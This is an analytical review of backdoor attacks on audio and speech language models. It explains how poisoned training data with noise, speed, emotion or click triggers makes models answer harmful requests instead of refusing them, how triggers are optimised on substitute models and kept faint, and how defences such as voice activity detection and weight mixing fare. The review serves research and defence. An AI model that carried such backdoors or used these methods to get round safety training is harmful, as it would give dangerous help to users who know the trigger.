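$$z = [\,\phi_e(\phi_a(x_a)) \,\|\, \phi_t(x_t)\,]$$

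If the sound takes up 100 positions and the prompt 20, z contains 120 vectors. They all have the same length, so the later layers can process sound and text together. These layers, written f below, combine information across positions. A final set of weights W then gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W f(z))$$

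The model chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Noise can influence the answer only if it changes the vectors that come from the sound. In a model that represents audio as tokens from a fixed list of sounds, faint noise might change some tokens to neighbouring entries or leave them all the same. MiniCPM-o, one of the three models in the experiments, uses continuous vectors instead, so even a small change in the sound can alter them.

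A refusal is also a sequence of tokens, which safety training makes likely after a harmful request. Backdoor training makes an answer likely when the same kind of request contains added noise. The words do not distinguish the two cases, so the model has to use the noise.

### Training the models to answer when noise is present

The attacker in this scenario can see the whole model and change some of the training data, but does not control the training procedure. Full access seems unnecessary, because the formula for the added noise does not depend on the model's parameters:

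$$A'(t) = A(t) + \lambda\, N(t; \psi), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

Here A is the speech, N is the noise, ψ is the set of parameters that control the noise's character, and λ scales the noise. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for shaped noise, but the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the original power of the speech and the noise as well as on λ. If the speech and the unscaled noise have equal power, a λ of 0.1 gives a ratio of 20 decibels and a λ of 1 gives 0 decibels. If the unscaled noise has a hundredth of the speech's power, a λ of 1 gives 20 decibels.

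Lin and colleagues built AudioSafe, a set of 2,000 items for training and testing that covers nine types of harm, including fraud, harassment and malware. They added the trigger to 5% of the training recordings and replaced the refusals to those recordings with answers. The main text does not give the split between training and test data, but 5% of all 2,000 items would be only 100 recordings. The researchers also mixed in 1,000 helpful conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, to keep the models useful for ordinary requests. Counting those conversations, at most about 3.3% of the training data was poisoned.

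This design makes the rule easy to learn. Almost every other harmful request in the training data led to a refusal, so the noise reliably marked the exceptions. A general training set would contain fewer harmful requests and many noisy recordings with harmless answers, so 100 altered recordings might have less effect.

The researchers then tested the models on three published sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Clean accuracy here is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure does not measure how well the model still transcribes speech or answers ordinary questions.

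### Noise worked on every model and test set

The table gives the attack success rate of the noise trigger.

| Test set | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafe | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| AdvBench | 98.1% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 89.1% | 96.0% | 86.1% | 90.4% |

Without the noise, the same models refused at least 98% of the requests in every test. The noise therefore made them usually answer instead, even when they had not seen the requests in training.

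The differences between models are less certain because the test sets were probably small. Every MaliciousInstruct figure is a whole percentage, as it would be with a set of 100 requests. With that many requests, a measured success rate of 90% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 83% to 94%.

Changes of speed and emotion worked even better than noise on average, while accent and volume did much worse:

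| Trigger | AudioSafe | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Emotion | 100.0% | 98.0% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 53.0% | 8.0% | 52.0% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

The accent results show why the attack success rate needs to be compared with results on clean inputs. On AdvBench, models trained with the accent trigger gave harmful answers to 53.0% of requests with the trigger, but they also failed to refuse 45.3% of requests without it. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from a general drop in refusals. Models trained with the noise trigger gave harmful answers to 99.0% of requests with the trigger and failed to refuse less than 1% of requests without it.

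In the main text, Lin and colleagues also do not report how often untampered models answer harmful requests when the recording contains the same noise. *AudioTrust*, a benchmark covering 14 open and closed audio language models, found that background noise, accent and timbre can be used to manipulate models without any backdoor. Some of the 88.7% could therefore come from the noise itself, although one of the defence tests below suggests that the share is small, at least for Qwen2-Audio.

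The researchers also varied the poisoning rate. Emotion triggers exceeded 90% success on all models at a rate of 3%, which is at most 60 recordings. Success with speed and noise triggers depended more on the model. MiniCPM-o reached 85.6% at a rate of 2%, while the Qwen models typically needed more altered recordings. Lin and colleagues do not say whether the 85.6% is for speed or noise. In their introduction, they claim more than 95% success for both speed and emotion at 3%, which doesn't fit this description well.

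All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and their results may not hold for successors such as Qwen3.5-Omni. *You Are the Trigger*, a later paper that cites this work, extends the idea by using the speaker's own voice as the trigger, but does not test added noise.

### Why a change of volume failed

A volume trigger multiplies the whole recording by a factor α. In a log-mel spectrogram, this adds the same amount to every value:

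$$20 \log_{10} \alpha$$

Halving the amplitude lowers every band in every frame by 6 decibels, so the pattern of the speech stays the same. Lin and colleagues conclude that audio language models are inherently robust to changes in amplitude.

The test does not support such a broad conclusion, because the main text does not give the value of α and a larger change might have worked. A simpler explanation is that clean recordings already vary in volume. A speaker who doubles their distance from a microphone in an open space sounds about 6 decibels quieter, so a slightly quieter recording resembles many clean ones. Cai and colleagues showed that a distinctive pattern of loudness can still serve as a trigger in speaker identification.

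The volume trigger's failure helps explain why the noise worked. Adding noise 20 decibels below the speech raises the recording's total level by only 0.04 decibels, and noise as strong as the speech raises it by only 3 decibels. The models therefore probably relied on some property of the noise other than the added loudness, such as its spectrum or the way it fills the pauses.

However, the volume test does not show that the noise level is unimportant, because turning a recording up or down changes the speech and the noise together and keeps the signal-to-noise ratio the same. Finding out how faint the noise can be requires changing λ while the speech stays the same, and the main text contains no such test. In speaker recognition, Zhai and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues both found that louder triggers worked better.

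The volume trigger also damaged ordinary behaviour more than the successful triggers did. Models trained with it refused only 70.3% of the clean requests in AdvBench. Since they could not distinguish the altered recordings from the others, they may have learned to answer harmful requests a little more often in general. This doesn't fully explain the low refusal rate, because they gave harmful answers to only 6.7% of the triggered requests. Some replies to clean requests may have been irrelevant, and so counted neither as refusals nor as harmful answers.

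### Was the noise shaped, and could people hear it?

In the abstract, Lin and colleagues describe the "strategic injection of spectrally tailored noise", which suggests noise confined to chosen frequency bands. The phrase also appears in the abstract published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in March 2026. But in the method section they call the same trigger "Perceptible Noise Injection" and refer to natural environmental noises. In the introduction, they give vehicle noise and fragments of conversation as examples.

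A recording of traffic has a characteristic spectrum, with more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, but it has not been filtered to a specific band. The main text gives no band limits, spectrum plot, signal-to-noise ratio, playback level or value of λ, and it reports no listening test. Without these details, readers cannot repeat the earlier masking calculations for this noise or judge how much it changes the model's input.

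This most likely means that people can hear the noise but would take it for part of the scene. Such noise would fool a casual listener, but it would not be inaudible. Lin and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe earlier audio backdoors as "imperceptible white noise" or tiny changes in volume. One of the papers they cite used a 21,000-hertz tone, and the other used a raised or replaced voice.

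The experiments also do not show whether the noise's spectrum mattered. The models might have learned to recognise one particular noise, or to answer any noisy recording. To find out, an experimenter could train a model with noise in one band and test it with equally strong noise in another. If the second noise worked as well, shaping the first would have made no difference.

A developer would find the backdoor more easily if any traffic noise set it off, because a routine safety test with noisy recordings would reveal it and users in cars would set it off by accident. Both are much less likely if the backdoor responds only to a narrow pattern of noise.

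### What the training losses can show

Lin and colleagues support their claim of stealth with the training loss, the total penalty for errors that training tries to reduce. They trained each model on clean data and again on data with the trigger, and subtracted one loss from the other at every step t:

$$D(t) = L_{\text{triggered}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

They then calculated D's variance and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) over all the steps. They take low values to mean that poisoned training looks like normal training.

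Neither number supports that reading. The variance measures how much the difference varies, not how large it is. If the poisoned loss were always 1 higher than the clean loss, the curves would be clearly apart but the variance would be zero. The coefficient of variation can be even more misleading because it falls as the average difference grows.

The average difference can be calculated from the two published numbers. Many of the coefficients are negative, which the printed formula cannot produce because it divides by the absolute value of the mean. Lin and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient to mean that the loss is lower with the trigger, so they presumably divided by the mean itself. On that assumption, the figures for the noise trigger are as follows.

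| Model | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Implied average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | 0.0233 | −0.121 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.0113 | −2.337 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0040 | 0.238 | +0.26 |

Noise in MiniCPM-o has the coefficient closest to zero of any model and trigger combination, yet it has the largest implied difference, a drop in loss of 1.26. If the loss is the usual one for language models, this drop means that the model gave the correct token about 3.5 times the probability on average. That seems inconsistent with the researchers' statement that the loss curves closely mirror each other, so the table may contain an error. The volume trigger in MiniCPM-o has the coefficient furthest from zero, −4.37, but its implied difference is only −0.03.

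A developer could not make this comparison, because it requires a second training run on data known to be clean. With only the poisoned run, they would have to notice something odd in a single loss curve, and a few altered recordings probably change that curve very little. The loss is therefore weak evidence for ruling out a backdoor. It also doesn't show whether a person would notice the noise in the recordings or the helpful answers paired with harmful requests.

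### Removing the parts without speech

Voice activity detection almost eliminated the noise attack. Lin and colleagues passed the recordings through Silero-VAD, a widely available detector, before giving them to the models. The table compares the attack success rates on AudioSafe with and without the detector.

| Trigger | Without detector (average) | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | With detector (average) |
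|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 88.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Speed | 100.0% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100.0% | 35.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 15.0% | 42.2% | 68.0% | 41.7% |

The models trained with noise still refused at least 99.4% of the clean requests. The detector was much less effective against speed, emotion and accent, which are properties of the speech itself.

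Isolating the speech in a recording is different from removing background noise, though Lin and colleagues describe the detector as doing both. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) explain in *Hidden in Plain Sound* that Silero-VAD divides the recording into chunks and scores each one for how likely it is to contain speech. The software then drops the low-scoring chunks and joins the rest. In their experiments, a chunk had 512 or 1,024 samples, which is 32 or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. Any noise underneath the speech stays in the remaining chunks.

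If the noise in Lin and colleagues' experiments ran through the whole recording, some of it must still have reached the models after this treatment. The attack failed anyway, so the models had probably learned to recognise the noise in the pauses or at the edges of the recording. This fits the earlier example of a faint tone, which barely changed the model's input during speech but stood out in a pause. The noise is much easier to detect in the pauses, so training puts little pressure on a model to respond to it under the speech.

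The result has other possible explanations. The researchers may have added the noise only before or after the speech, in which case the detector would have removed all of it. The model may also have learned the trigger as an unbroken stretch of noise, which the cuts interrupt. Or the detector may have misclassified some noisy speech as noise and removed the words. The attack success rate would then fall simply because the request never reached the model, and the clean accuracy would not show this because it is measured on recordings without noise.

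Measuring how well the models understand the triggered recordings after the detector has processed them would help to decide between these explanations. So would measuring the attack success rate when the noise covers only the pauses or only the speech. Lin and colleagues report neither measurement in the main text, which refers readers to an appendix for the settings of both defences they tried.

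### Everyday sounds in Whisper

The position of the trigger is known in the 2024 experiments of Bartolini and colleagues. They attacked the smallest version of the speech recogniser Whisper, which has 39 million parameters. In their scenario, the victim is a laboratory that downloads a set of spoken commands to adapt Whisper for a robotic vehicle.

Seven people each recorded 100 commands. The researchers added copies with background noise and some recordings of background noise alone, which brought the training set to 1,700 recordings. As triggers they chose sounds that would be unsurprising in an industrial building: a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. They placed the sound before or after the speech and added a phrase such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop" to the transcript. They trained the model five times for every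 combination of five sounds, five phrases and four poisoning rates.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, every trigger sound produced the chosen phrase about 90% of the time when it came directly before or after speech. The poisoning affected the transcription of ordinary speech by less than 0.5%. The sound of the hydraulic lift produced the phrase barely 60% of the time when played on its own. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it resembled background noise in the clean training recordings, whose transcripts lacked the phrase. If they are right, a developer can weaken a noise trigger by adding plenty of similar noise with correct transcripts to the training data.

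In models with a poisoning rate of 2%, the voice activity detector Silero-VAD almost eliminated the attacks with the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. It worked least well against the car horn after speech, where the success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. The score of each chunk depends partly on the chunks before it, so a long sentence may have kept the score high when the horn began. Turning the volume down before the detector scored the recording also lowered the success rate in most cases, because the scores for other sounds dropped while those for speech stayed similar.

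The 1.3% that Lin and colleagues report is therefore unusually good for this defence. The hydraulic lift, the steadiest sound in Whisper, was among the easiest to remove, which suggests that the detector can separate steady background noise from speech more easily than it can a sudden loud sound.

### Mixing in clean weights

Lin and colleagues also tried to repair the models themselves with Fine-Mixing, a method first developed for text models. It combines the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean one. If poisoned training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a simple average of the two models would put it at 0.55, leaving half of the change. Reducing such changes is meant to disable the backdoor while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

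For the noise trigger, the outcome was different in each model.

| Model | Attack success before mixing | Attack success after mixing | Clean accuracy after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| MiniCPM-o | 86.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% |

Mixing worked as intended only in Qwen2-Audio. That result partly makes up for the missing comparison with untampered models. The mixed model received the same noise and still gave no harmful answers, so noise alone is probably not enough to make Qwen2-Audio produce them. This evidence is indirect because the mixed model is not the untampered one.

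Qwen2.5-Omni no longer answered the triggered requests, but it also stopped refusing the clean ones. Lin and colleagues report that it produced hallucinations and irrelevant replies. Its attack success rate of 0% therefore means little.

In MiniCPM-o, the noise trigger worked slightly better after mixing than before, but mixing cut the emotion backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, with a clean accuracy of 100%. How well mixing works therefore depends on the trigger as well as the model. The experiment does not show why, or which component of MiniCPM-o is responsible for the response to noise.

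The attack success rate after mixing averages 30.9%, but this does not represent any of the three models well. A developer using the method would need a clean version of the model to start with, and would have to check each repaired model for harmful answers and for performance on ordinary tasks.

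## Triggers shaped by optimisation

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers chose a tone, click or everyday sound in advance and then trained the model to respond to it. An attacker can instead adjust noise sample by sample until a model responds strongly to it. Schönherr and colleagues computed their adversarial examples in a similar way. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds the computed noise to the training data, and training can strengthen a response that the noise already tends to produce.

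### Computing the noise on a substitute model

The best noise for a trigger depends on the poisoned model, but that model has to be trained on the noise first. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed the noise and the model together, which requires control of the training. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't require that control.

Their attacker can alter recordings of one target word but sees neither the rest of the training data nor the model. The attacker collects recordings of other words, trains a substitute model on these and the target word, and computes the noise on the substitute. The method relies on the tendency of models trained on similar data to respond in similar ways. It looks for the noise δ that minimises

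$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\tau} L\big(f_s(x + \delta_\tau + w),\; y_t\big), \qquad |\delta| \le \varepsilon$$

Here f_s is the substitute, δ_τ is the noise starting at time τ, w is a background sound and y_t is the target word. The penalty L is small when the substitute outputs the target word, and ε limits the noise's amplitude.

The optimisation keeps the substitute's parameters fixed and changes the noise in small steps that reduce the penalty. Each step starts the noise at a random time and uses a random background sound. Noise that works only at the start of a recording, or only in silence, does badly over many steps, so the final noise should work at most positions and with most background sounds.

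In the main tests, the noise lasted half a second in one-second recordings, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. This ratio compares the total energy of the recording with that of the noise. Because the noise is only half as long, it is about 27 decibels below the recording's average level while it plays.

### Poisoning without false labels

Lan and colleagues altered only recordings of the target word, so every label remained correct. Correct labels make a trigger harder to learn, because training strengthens the link between trigger and label mainly while the model gives the label too low a probability. With a false label, that probability stays low until the model responds to the trigger, but with a correct label it rises as soon as the model recognises the word, and training then does little to link the noise to the label. Computed noise has an advantage because the substitute model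 already associates it with the target word.

The researchers altered 70% of the target word's recordings, or about 7% of the training set if the ten words are equally common. They compared the computed noise with a whistle, both placed at random positions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Task | Whistle | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten English words | 56.65% | 99.83% |
| Eight Persian football terms | 56.33% | 98.29% |
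| Eight longer English commands | 43.59% | 89.05% |
| Ten speakers | 59.49% | 98.20% |

With the computed noise, clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the accuracy without poisoning. The success rate remained above 80% at low poisoning rates, and the lowest tested was 10% of the target word's recordings, or about 1% of the training set. Cai and colleagues' clean-label attack needed a poisoning rate of 9% to reach 81% success, though it used a different trigger and different networks.

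Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. Noise that makes the substitute model output the target word could also fool a model with no backdoor, as an adversarial example does. Lan and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

The attacker also knew more than the phrase "limited knowledge" in the paper's title suggests. For the English words, the attacker trained the substitute model on 25 other words from the same dataset, Speech Commands, so the recordings had similar speakers and microphones. An attacker who had to gather recordings elsewhere might do worse. The number of other words mattered little, since the attack still succeeded 99.74% of the time with only five.

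The substitute didn't need the same design as the target. The researchers tried all 16 pairings of four networks, and nine exceeded 99% on the English words. The lowest rates, 92.85% for English and 78.33% for Persian, both came from attacks on a recurrent network. All these systems choose from a fixed list, and Lan and colleagues think the method has limited use against software that transcribes free speech.

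### What listeners noticed

Lan and colleagues played 100 recordings to each of 20 volunteers, who already knew the basics of backdoor attacks, and asked them whether each recording was clean or suspicious. Seventy recordings were clean, and the other 30 had noise at one of three levels, with ten recordings at each level.

| Recordings | Judged clean |
|---|---|
| No noise | 78.4% |
| Noise at 40 dB | 72% |
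| Noise at 30 dB | 68% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 32% |

The researchers describe the 68% for noisy recordings as close to the 78.4% for clean ones. With 200 answers for the noisy recordings and 1,400 for the clean ones, chance alone would seldom produce a ten-point gap. Repeated answers from the same 20 people make this less certain, but some listeners probably noticed the noise at 30 decibels. Making the noise quieter weakens the attack, whose success rate began to fall above 30 decibels.

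In a second test, the volunteers judged whistles clean in less than 20% of cases and were unsure in nearly half. A whistle is an ordinary sound, but it becomes conspicuous when it appears in many recordings.

### Playing the noise in a room

In the first loudspeaker test, a phone played recordings that already contained the noise, and a laptop 1 metre away recorded them. The attack on English words succeeded 82.67% of the time in a quiet laboratory and 63.56% in a restaurant. Accuracy on clean recordings also fell to 72.69% in the restaurant. In one comparison at 1 metre, allowing for background sound during the preparation raised the attack success rate by 8.06 points and accuracy on clean recordings by 7.41 points.

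In the second test, six people spoke the commands while the phone played only the noise. The attack succeeded at least 79% of the time for every speaker. However, the noise was as loud as the speech, at 55 decibels, in a room with a background level of about 38 decibels, so anyone present would almost certainly have heard it.

| Volume of the noise | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 45 dB | 57.96% |
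| 50 dB | 79.63% |
| 55 dB | 81.48% |
| 60 dB | 92.96% |
| 65 dB | 94.07% |

In the live-speech test, even the quietest noise was only 10 decibels below the speech, and most answers in the listening test had rated noise 20 decibels below the speech as suspicious. Lan and colleagues therefore showed that the noise can be faint in a file and that it can work during live speech, but they did not show both with the same version of the attack.

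### What a learned prompt is

FlowMur still requires someone to train a model on the altered recordings. A later attack leaves the model unchanged and puts the backdoor in a small file that the model uses to perform a particular task.

The target is PENGI, an audio language model with an audio encoder and a text encoder. To classify a recording, PENGI compares the recording's vector with the vector for each category's name and picks the most similar. The result depends on how the text is worded. In *PALM*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2024) found that PENGI's accuracy on 50 kinds of everyday sound rose from 43.30% with bare category names to 53.49% with a short phrase in front of them.

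A learned prompt replaces the search for good wording with training. In the PALM method, each category i has a text vector t and an adjustable vector z:

$$t_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\,t_i + \lambda_i z_i$$

The number λ sets how much of each vector to use. Training changes only z and λ, while both encoders stay frozen. With ten categories and 1,024 numbers per vector, the prompt has 10,250 numbers, or about 41 kilobytes. *DF-PALM* (2026) also keeps the encoders frozen but adapts the category vectors to each recording, which raised average accuracy by 4.11 points over PALM, to 80.69%.

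Prompts are small files that are easy to share, and some services supply them ready-made. A user could download PENGI from its developers, confirm that nobody has altered it, and still install a backdoor by loading a stranger's prompt. Reading the prompt would not reveal the backdoor, because the prompt contains numbers instead of words. Tests on ordinary recordings would show normal accuracy.

### Training the prompt and the noise together

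Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanWave*, planted a backdoor in such a prompt. The attacker needs full access to the frozen model and trains the prompt together with a trigger in two parts:

$$x' = F(x + \delta_t) \odot \delta_s$$

The time part δ_t is noise half as long as the recording, added at a random position. F converts the sound to a spectrogram, and the frequency part δ_s multiplies each of the spectrogram's values by its own factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Training works as in an ordinary backdoor attack but adjusts only the prompt and the trigger.

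PENGI's audio encoder is frozen, so it cannot develop a new feature for a tone as an ordinary network can. The trigger therefore has to shift the recording's vector in a way the encoder already allows. The prompt can then move the target category's vector towards the shifted recordings. That vector must also match real sounds in the target category, which suggests that a badly chosen trigger sound would reduce clean accuracy more than a well-chosen one.

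The experiments covered 11 datasets, including musical instruments, street sounds, emotions in speech and music genres. Each prompt was trained on 16 recordings per category, with 5% of the recordings poisoned, or about three out of 64 for a dataset with four categories. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.20% | – |
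| Whistle at the start | 68.65% | 68.05% |
| Whistle at random positions | 68.96% | 68.82% |
| FlowMur's computed noise | 71.72% | 88.48% |
| TrojanWave's two-part trigger | 73.42% | 93.19% |

The whistles reduced clean accuracy most, as expected from the argument about the frozen encoder. TrojanWave lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but this understates the effect because accuracy rose on one dataset, CREMA-D, which contains emotional speech. There the backdoored prompt scored 40.16% and the clean one only 29.68%, probably because training on so few examples is unstable. Without CREMA-D, the average drop is 4.1 points.

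Its 4.7-point lead over FlowMur's noise is also uncertain. Hanif and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so their results do not show how much a different choice of training examples would matter. Some test sets were small too. The percentages for one set of Chinese opera percussion are consistent with a total of only 36 triggered recordings.

### The time part and the frequency part

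The attack success rate averaged 38.83% with only the time part of the trigger, 38.72% with only the frequency part, and 93.19% with both. Hanif and colleagues conclude that the two parts reinforce each other.

These averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Time part only | Frequency part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | 100.0% | 29.20% | 100.0% |
| RAVDESS (emotions) | 7.69% | 98.32% | 99.76% |
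| TUT2017 (places) | 4.92% | 32.95% | 100.0% |

In each of the emotion datasets, one part accounted for nearly all of the trigger's effect, but which part it was differed between datasets. The trigger clearly needed both parts only in the recordings of places.

The paper's appendix describes this as a test at the time of use, so the researchers apparently trained the two parts together and then left one out. The test therefore measures how much the finished prompt depends on each part, not how well a prompt trained with only one part would work. FlowMur's noise has no frequency part and reached 88.48% on the same model, so the benefit of adding one may be closer to 5 points than to 54.

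The frequency part also makes the attack harder to use. A loudspeaker can add noise to someone's speech but cannot multiply the values in the speech's spectrogram. An attacker who can submit only sound files would have to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, and Hanif and colleagues report no test of that step.

### Limits on loudness

FlowMur and TrojanWave both limit the size of the change but don't model masking, so neither moves the noise to where speech would hide it. The time-domain part of TrojanWave's trigger may reach an amplitude of 0.2, on a scale where the loudest possible sound is 1. The measured signal-to-noise ratio averaged 29.72 decibels, so the noise's amplitude was about a thirtieth of the recording's, much quieter than the limit allows. The ratio was between 28 and 31 decibels on all 11 datasets, so another step probably set the noise level.

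For the frequency part, Hanif and colleagues report a log-spectral distance of 0.1198 decibels. This is an average difference between two spectra, so a small value means that most of the spectrum barely changed, but it can miss an audible change in a small part of the recording. They call the triggers "largely imperceptible" based on these two numbers and report no listening test. In FlowMur's listening test, people judged speech with noise at 30 decibels to be clean less often than untouched speech, so the two numbers don't establish that TrojanWave's noise is inaudible.

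### Cleaning a suspect prompt

*TrojanWave* also proposes a defence, which starts from the suspect prompt p′ and trains a new prompt p on clean recordings. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(p) - \lambda\,\lVert p - p' \rVert_2$$

The first term keeps the prompt accurate. The second, weighted here by λ, rewards distance from the suspect prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 93.19% to 15.79% for TrojanWave's trigger, from 88.48% to 11.83% for FlowMur's noise, and to below 3% for the whistles. The defence left average accuracy on clean prompts almost unchanged, at 76.14%, so a user can run it without knowing whether a prompt has a backdoor.

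The averages include some failures. TrojanWave's trigger still succeeded 70.19% of the time on RAVDESS and 52.63% on a set of surveillance sounds. On these datasets, the noise may fool the model even with a clean prompt, because the attacker computed it for the same audio encoder. Hanif and colleagues do not report success rates for clean prompts, which would settle this.

A simpler defence is to discard the suspect prompt and train a new one. PALM can do this with 16 trustworthy recordings per category, the same number that cleaning requires. Cleaned prompts averaged 77.31% accuracy, against 76.20% for prompts trained only on clean data, but nearly all of that difference comes from CREMA-D. Cleaning would be more useful if the downloaded prompt was trained on much more data than the user has, a case the experiments do not cover.

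### What computed noise gains over chosen noise

Computed noise is most clearly useful when the labels stay correct. With false labels, a chosen sound often works well enough. In Wang and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests, at a poisoning rate of 20%, a simple tone succeeded 99.20% of the time and an environmental sound 100%. *GhostWord* (2026), an attack on speech transcription, deliberately uses simple added noise and suggests optimisation as a step towards attacks with correct labels.

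It is less clear whether computed noise can be quieter than simple sounds and still succeed as often. Lan and colleagues do not give the level of their whistle, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the difference in success came from the sound's shape or its loudness. Zhai and colleagues placed simple tones 45 decibels below the speech peaks, which is probably fainter than FlowMur's noise, but they used false labels and succeeded less often on a harder task. Computed noise also needs time to work. When the triggers lasted only a tenth of a second, the whistle worked better than FlowMur's noise.

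Software detected backdoors less reliably when the trigger was computed noise than when it was a whistle. One detector, which examines a model's internal responses, found the whistle backdoors in both the English and Persian models but FlowMur's only in the Persian ones.

In return, an attacker who optimises the trigger has to know more. A whistle can be used without any model, but FlowMur requires similar recordings and a good substitute model, and TrojanWave requires the frozen model itself. An attacker with that much access could instead alter the model and use an ordinary sound as the trigger. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) retrained two widely used speech models to produce useless internal representations whenever a sound such as a siren or a barking dog was present. The backdoor harmed performance on nine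 tasks, but it could not make a system give a particular answer, because the attacker did not know what the system's answers would be.

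## Where the learned response sits and whether retraining removes it

Developers of audio language models seldom train every part themselves. They often take an encoder from one source and a language model from another, then train a connector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model accepts. If someone plants a backdoor in one of these parts, the danger depends on whether the backdoor still works after the developer trains the rest.

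Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, studied this by combining clean and poisoned parts in one model. Fortier also led the earlier study that used clicks to target up to 50 speakers. A revised version of the newer paper has the title *Where Do Backdoors Live?*

### One click and four tasks

The model combined the speech encoder WavLM with a small language model, TinyLlama. The researchers trained the upper 15 of the encoder's 24 layers and the whole connector between the two. They left the language model's own parameters unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

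The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click placed at a random point in the recording. It was as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), so anyone listening would hear it. The researchers attacked four tasks separately. They first poisoned the whole model, then kept only the poisoned encoder and trained the other parts on clean recordings.

| Task | Chosen output | Poisoning rate | Attack success, whole model poisoned | Attack success, only the encoder poisoned |
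|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "This is a malicious sentence." | 5% | 99.20% | Failed |
| Emotion | Angry | 8.3% | 99.26% | 63.5% |
| Gender | Female | 5% | 94.41% | Failed |
| Age | 25 | 10% | 94.20% | Failed |

Poisoning the whole model hardly affected performance on clean recordings in three of the tasks. In the fourth, gender classification accuracy fell from 98.12% to 94.03%, which a careful customer might notice. The attack also worked with three other encoders, with success rates on transcription from 90.76% to 93.85%. These included Whisper's encoder, which takes a log-mel spectrogram, and wav2vec 2.0, which takes raw samples. A click as loud as speech is easy to detect in either format.

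### Mixing clean and poisoned parts

Fortier and colleagues also kept one of the three parts (the encoder, the connector or the language model's adapters) clean and frozen while they trained the other two on poisoned data. The model could learn the backdoor even with a clean encoder, although the encoder mattered more than the other two parts. Training only the adapters on poisoned data was not enough to implant the backdoor. The researchers suggest that this is because the language model turns information about the speech into text and does not encode new information about the sound.

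In the table's last column, the most relevant one to a developer who downloads an encoder, only the emotion backdoor survived, with a success rate of 63.5%. The clean emotion model was right about 61% of the time, so its errors would explain at most about 39 points of that rate, even if every wrong answer were "angry". Placing a poisoned connector or poisoned adapters in an otherwise clean model did not pass on the backdoor in either task tested, transcription or emotion.

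To find out where the other backdoors stopped, the researchers compared the vectors for 100 recordings with and without the click. A clean model produced almost identical vectors for the two versions. In the poisoned encoder, their cosine similarity fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After the vectors passed through a connector trained on clean data, they were nearly identical again for transcription, gender and age, but the similarity for emotion was only 0.93.

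The researchers think that clean training erases the backdoor when the false label strongly contradicts the recording, as a false transcript does. An emotion label is less certain, because the same voice could sound angry or afraid. However, the clean training data contained no clicks, so it could not directly correct the response to them. A connector trained on such data may ignore any part of the encoder's output that only the click affects. The emotion backdoor could survive if the poisoned encoder made clicked recordings resemble real angry speech, which the connector has to recognise. This doesn't explain why the gender backdoor failed, unless the ordinary cues to gender outweighed the click.

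The difference between male and female voices was also more prominent in the encoder's output than the click. When the researchers divided the recordings labelled with the chosen output into two groups by similarity, the groups mostly separated men from women, not clean recordings from poisoned ones. Dividing them into four groups put the poisoned recordings in one group, but the researchers had found that number by trial and error.

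### Why transcription needed repeated clicks

One click was enough to attack emotion, gender and age recognition, but not transcription. Three clicks in a row also failed on transcription. The attack worked when the researchers repeated the click every second, and they then varied the gap between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds to imitate typing. A ten-second recording would contain about nine clicks, which together cover two seconds.

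Fortier and colleagues explain that an emotion classifier gives one answer for the whole recording, while a transcript follows the speech from beginning to end. The trigger therefore has to override the words throughout to replace the entire transcript. Bartolini and colleagues' Whisper experiments fit this explanation. A single sound before or after the speech was enough in those experiments, but it only had to add a phrase at that point.

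The attack by Yun and colleagues on shared encoders shows that a short sound can still disrupt a whole transcript if the attacker trains the encoder for that purpose. The need for repetition may therefore come from ordinary training on false transcripts rather than from a limit on how far one sound can affect the encoder.

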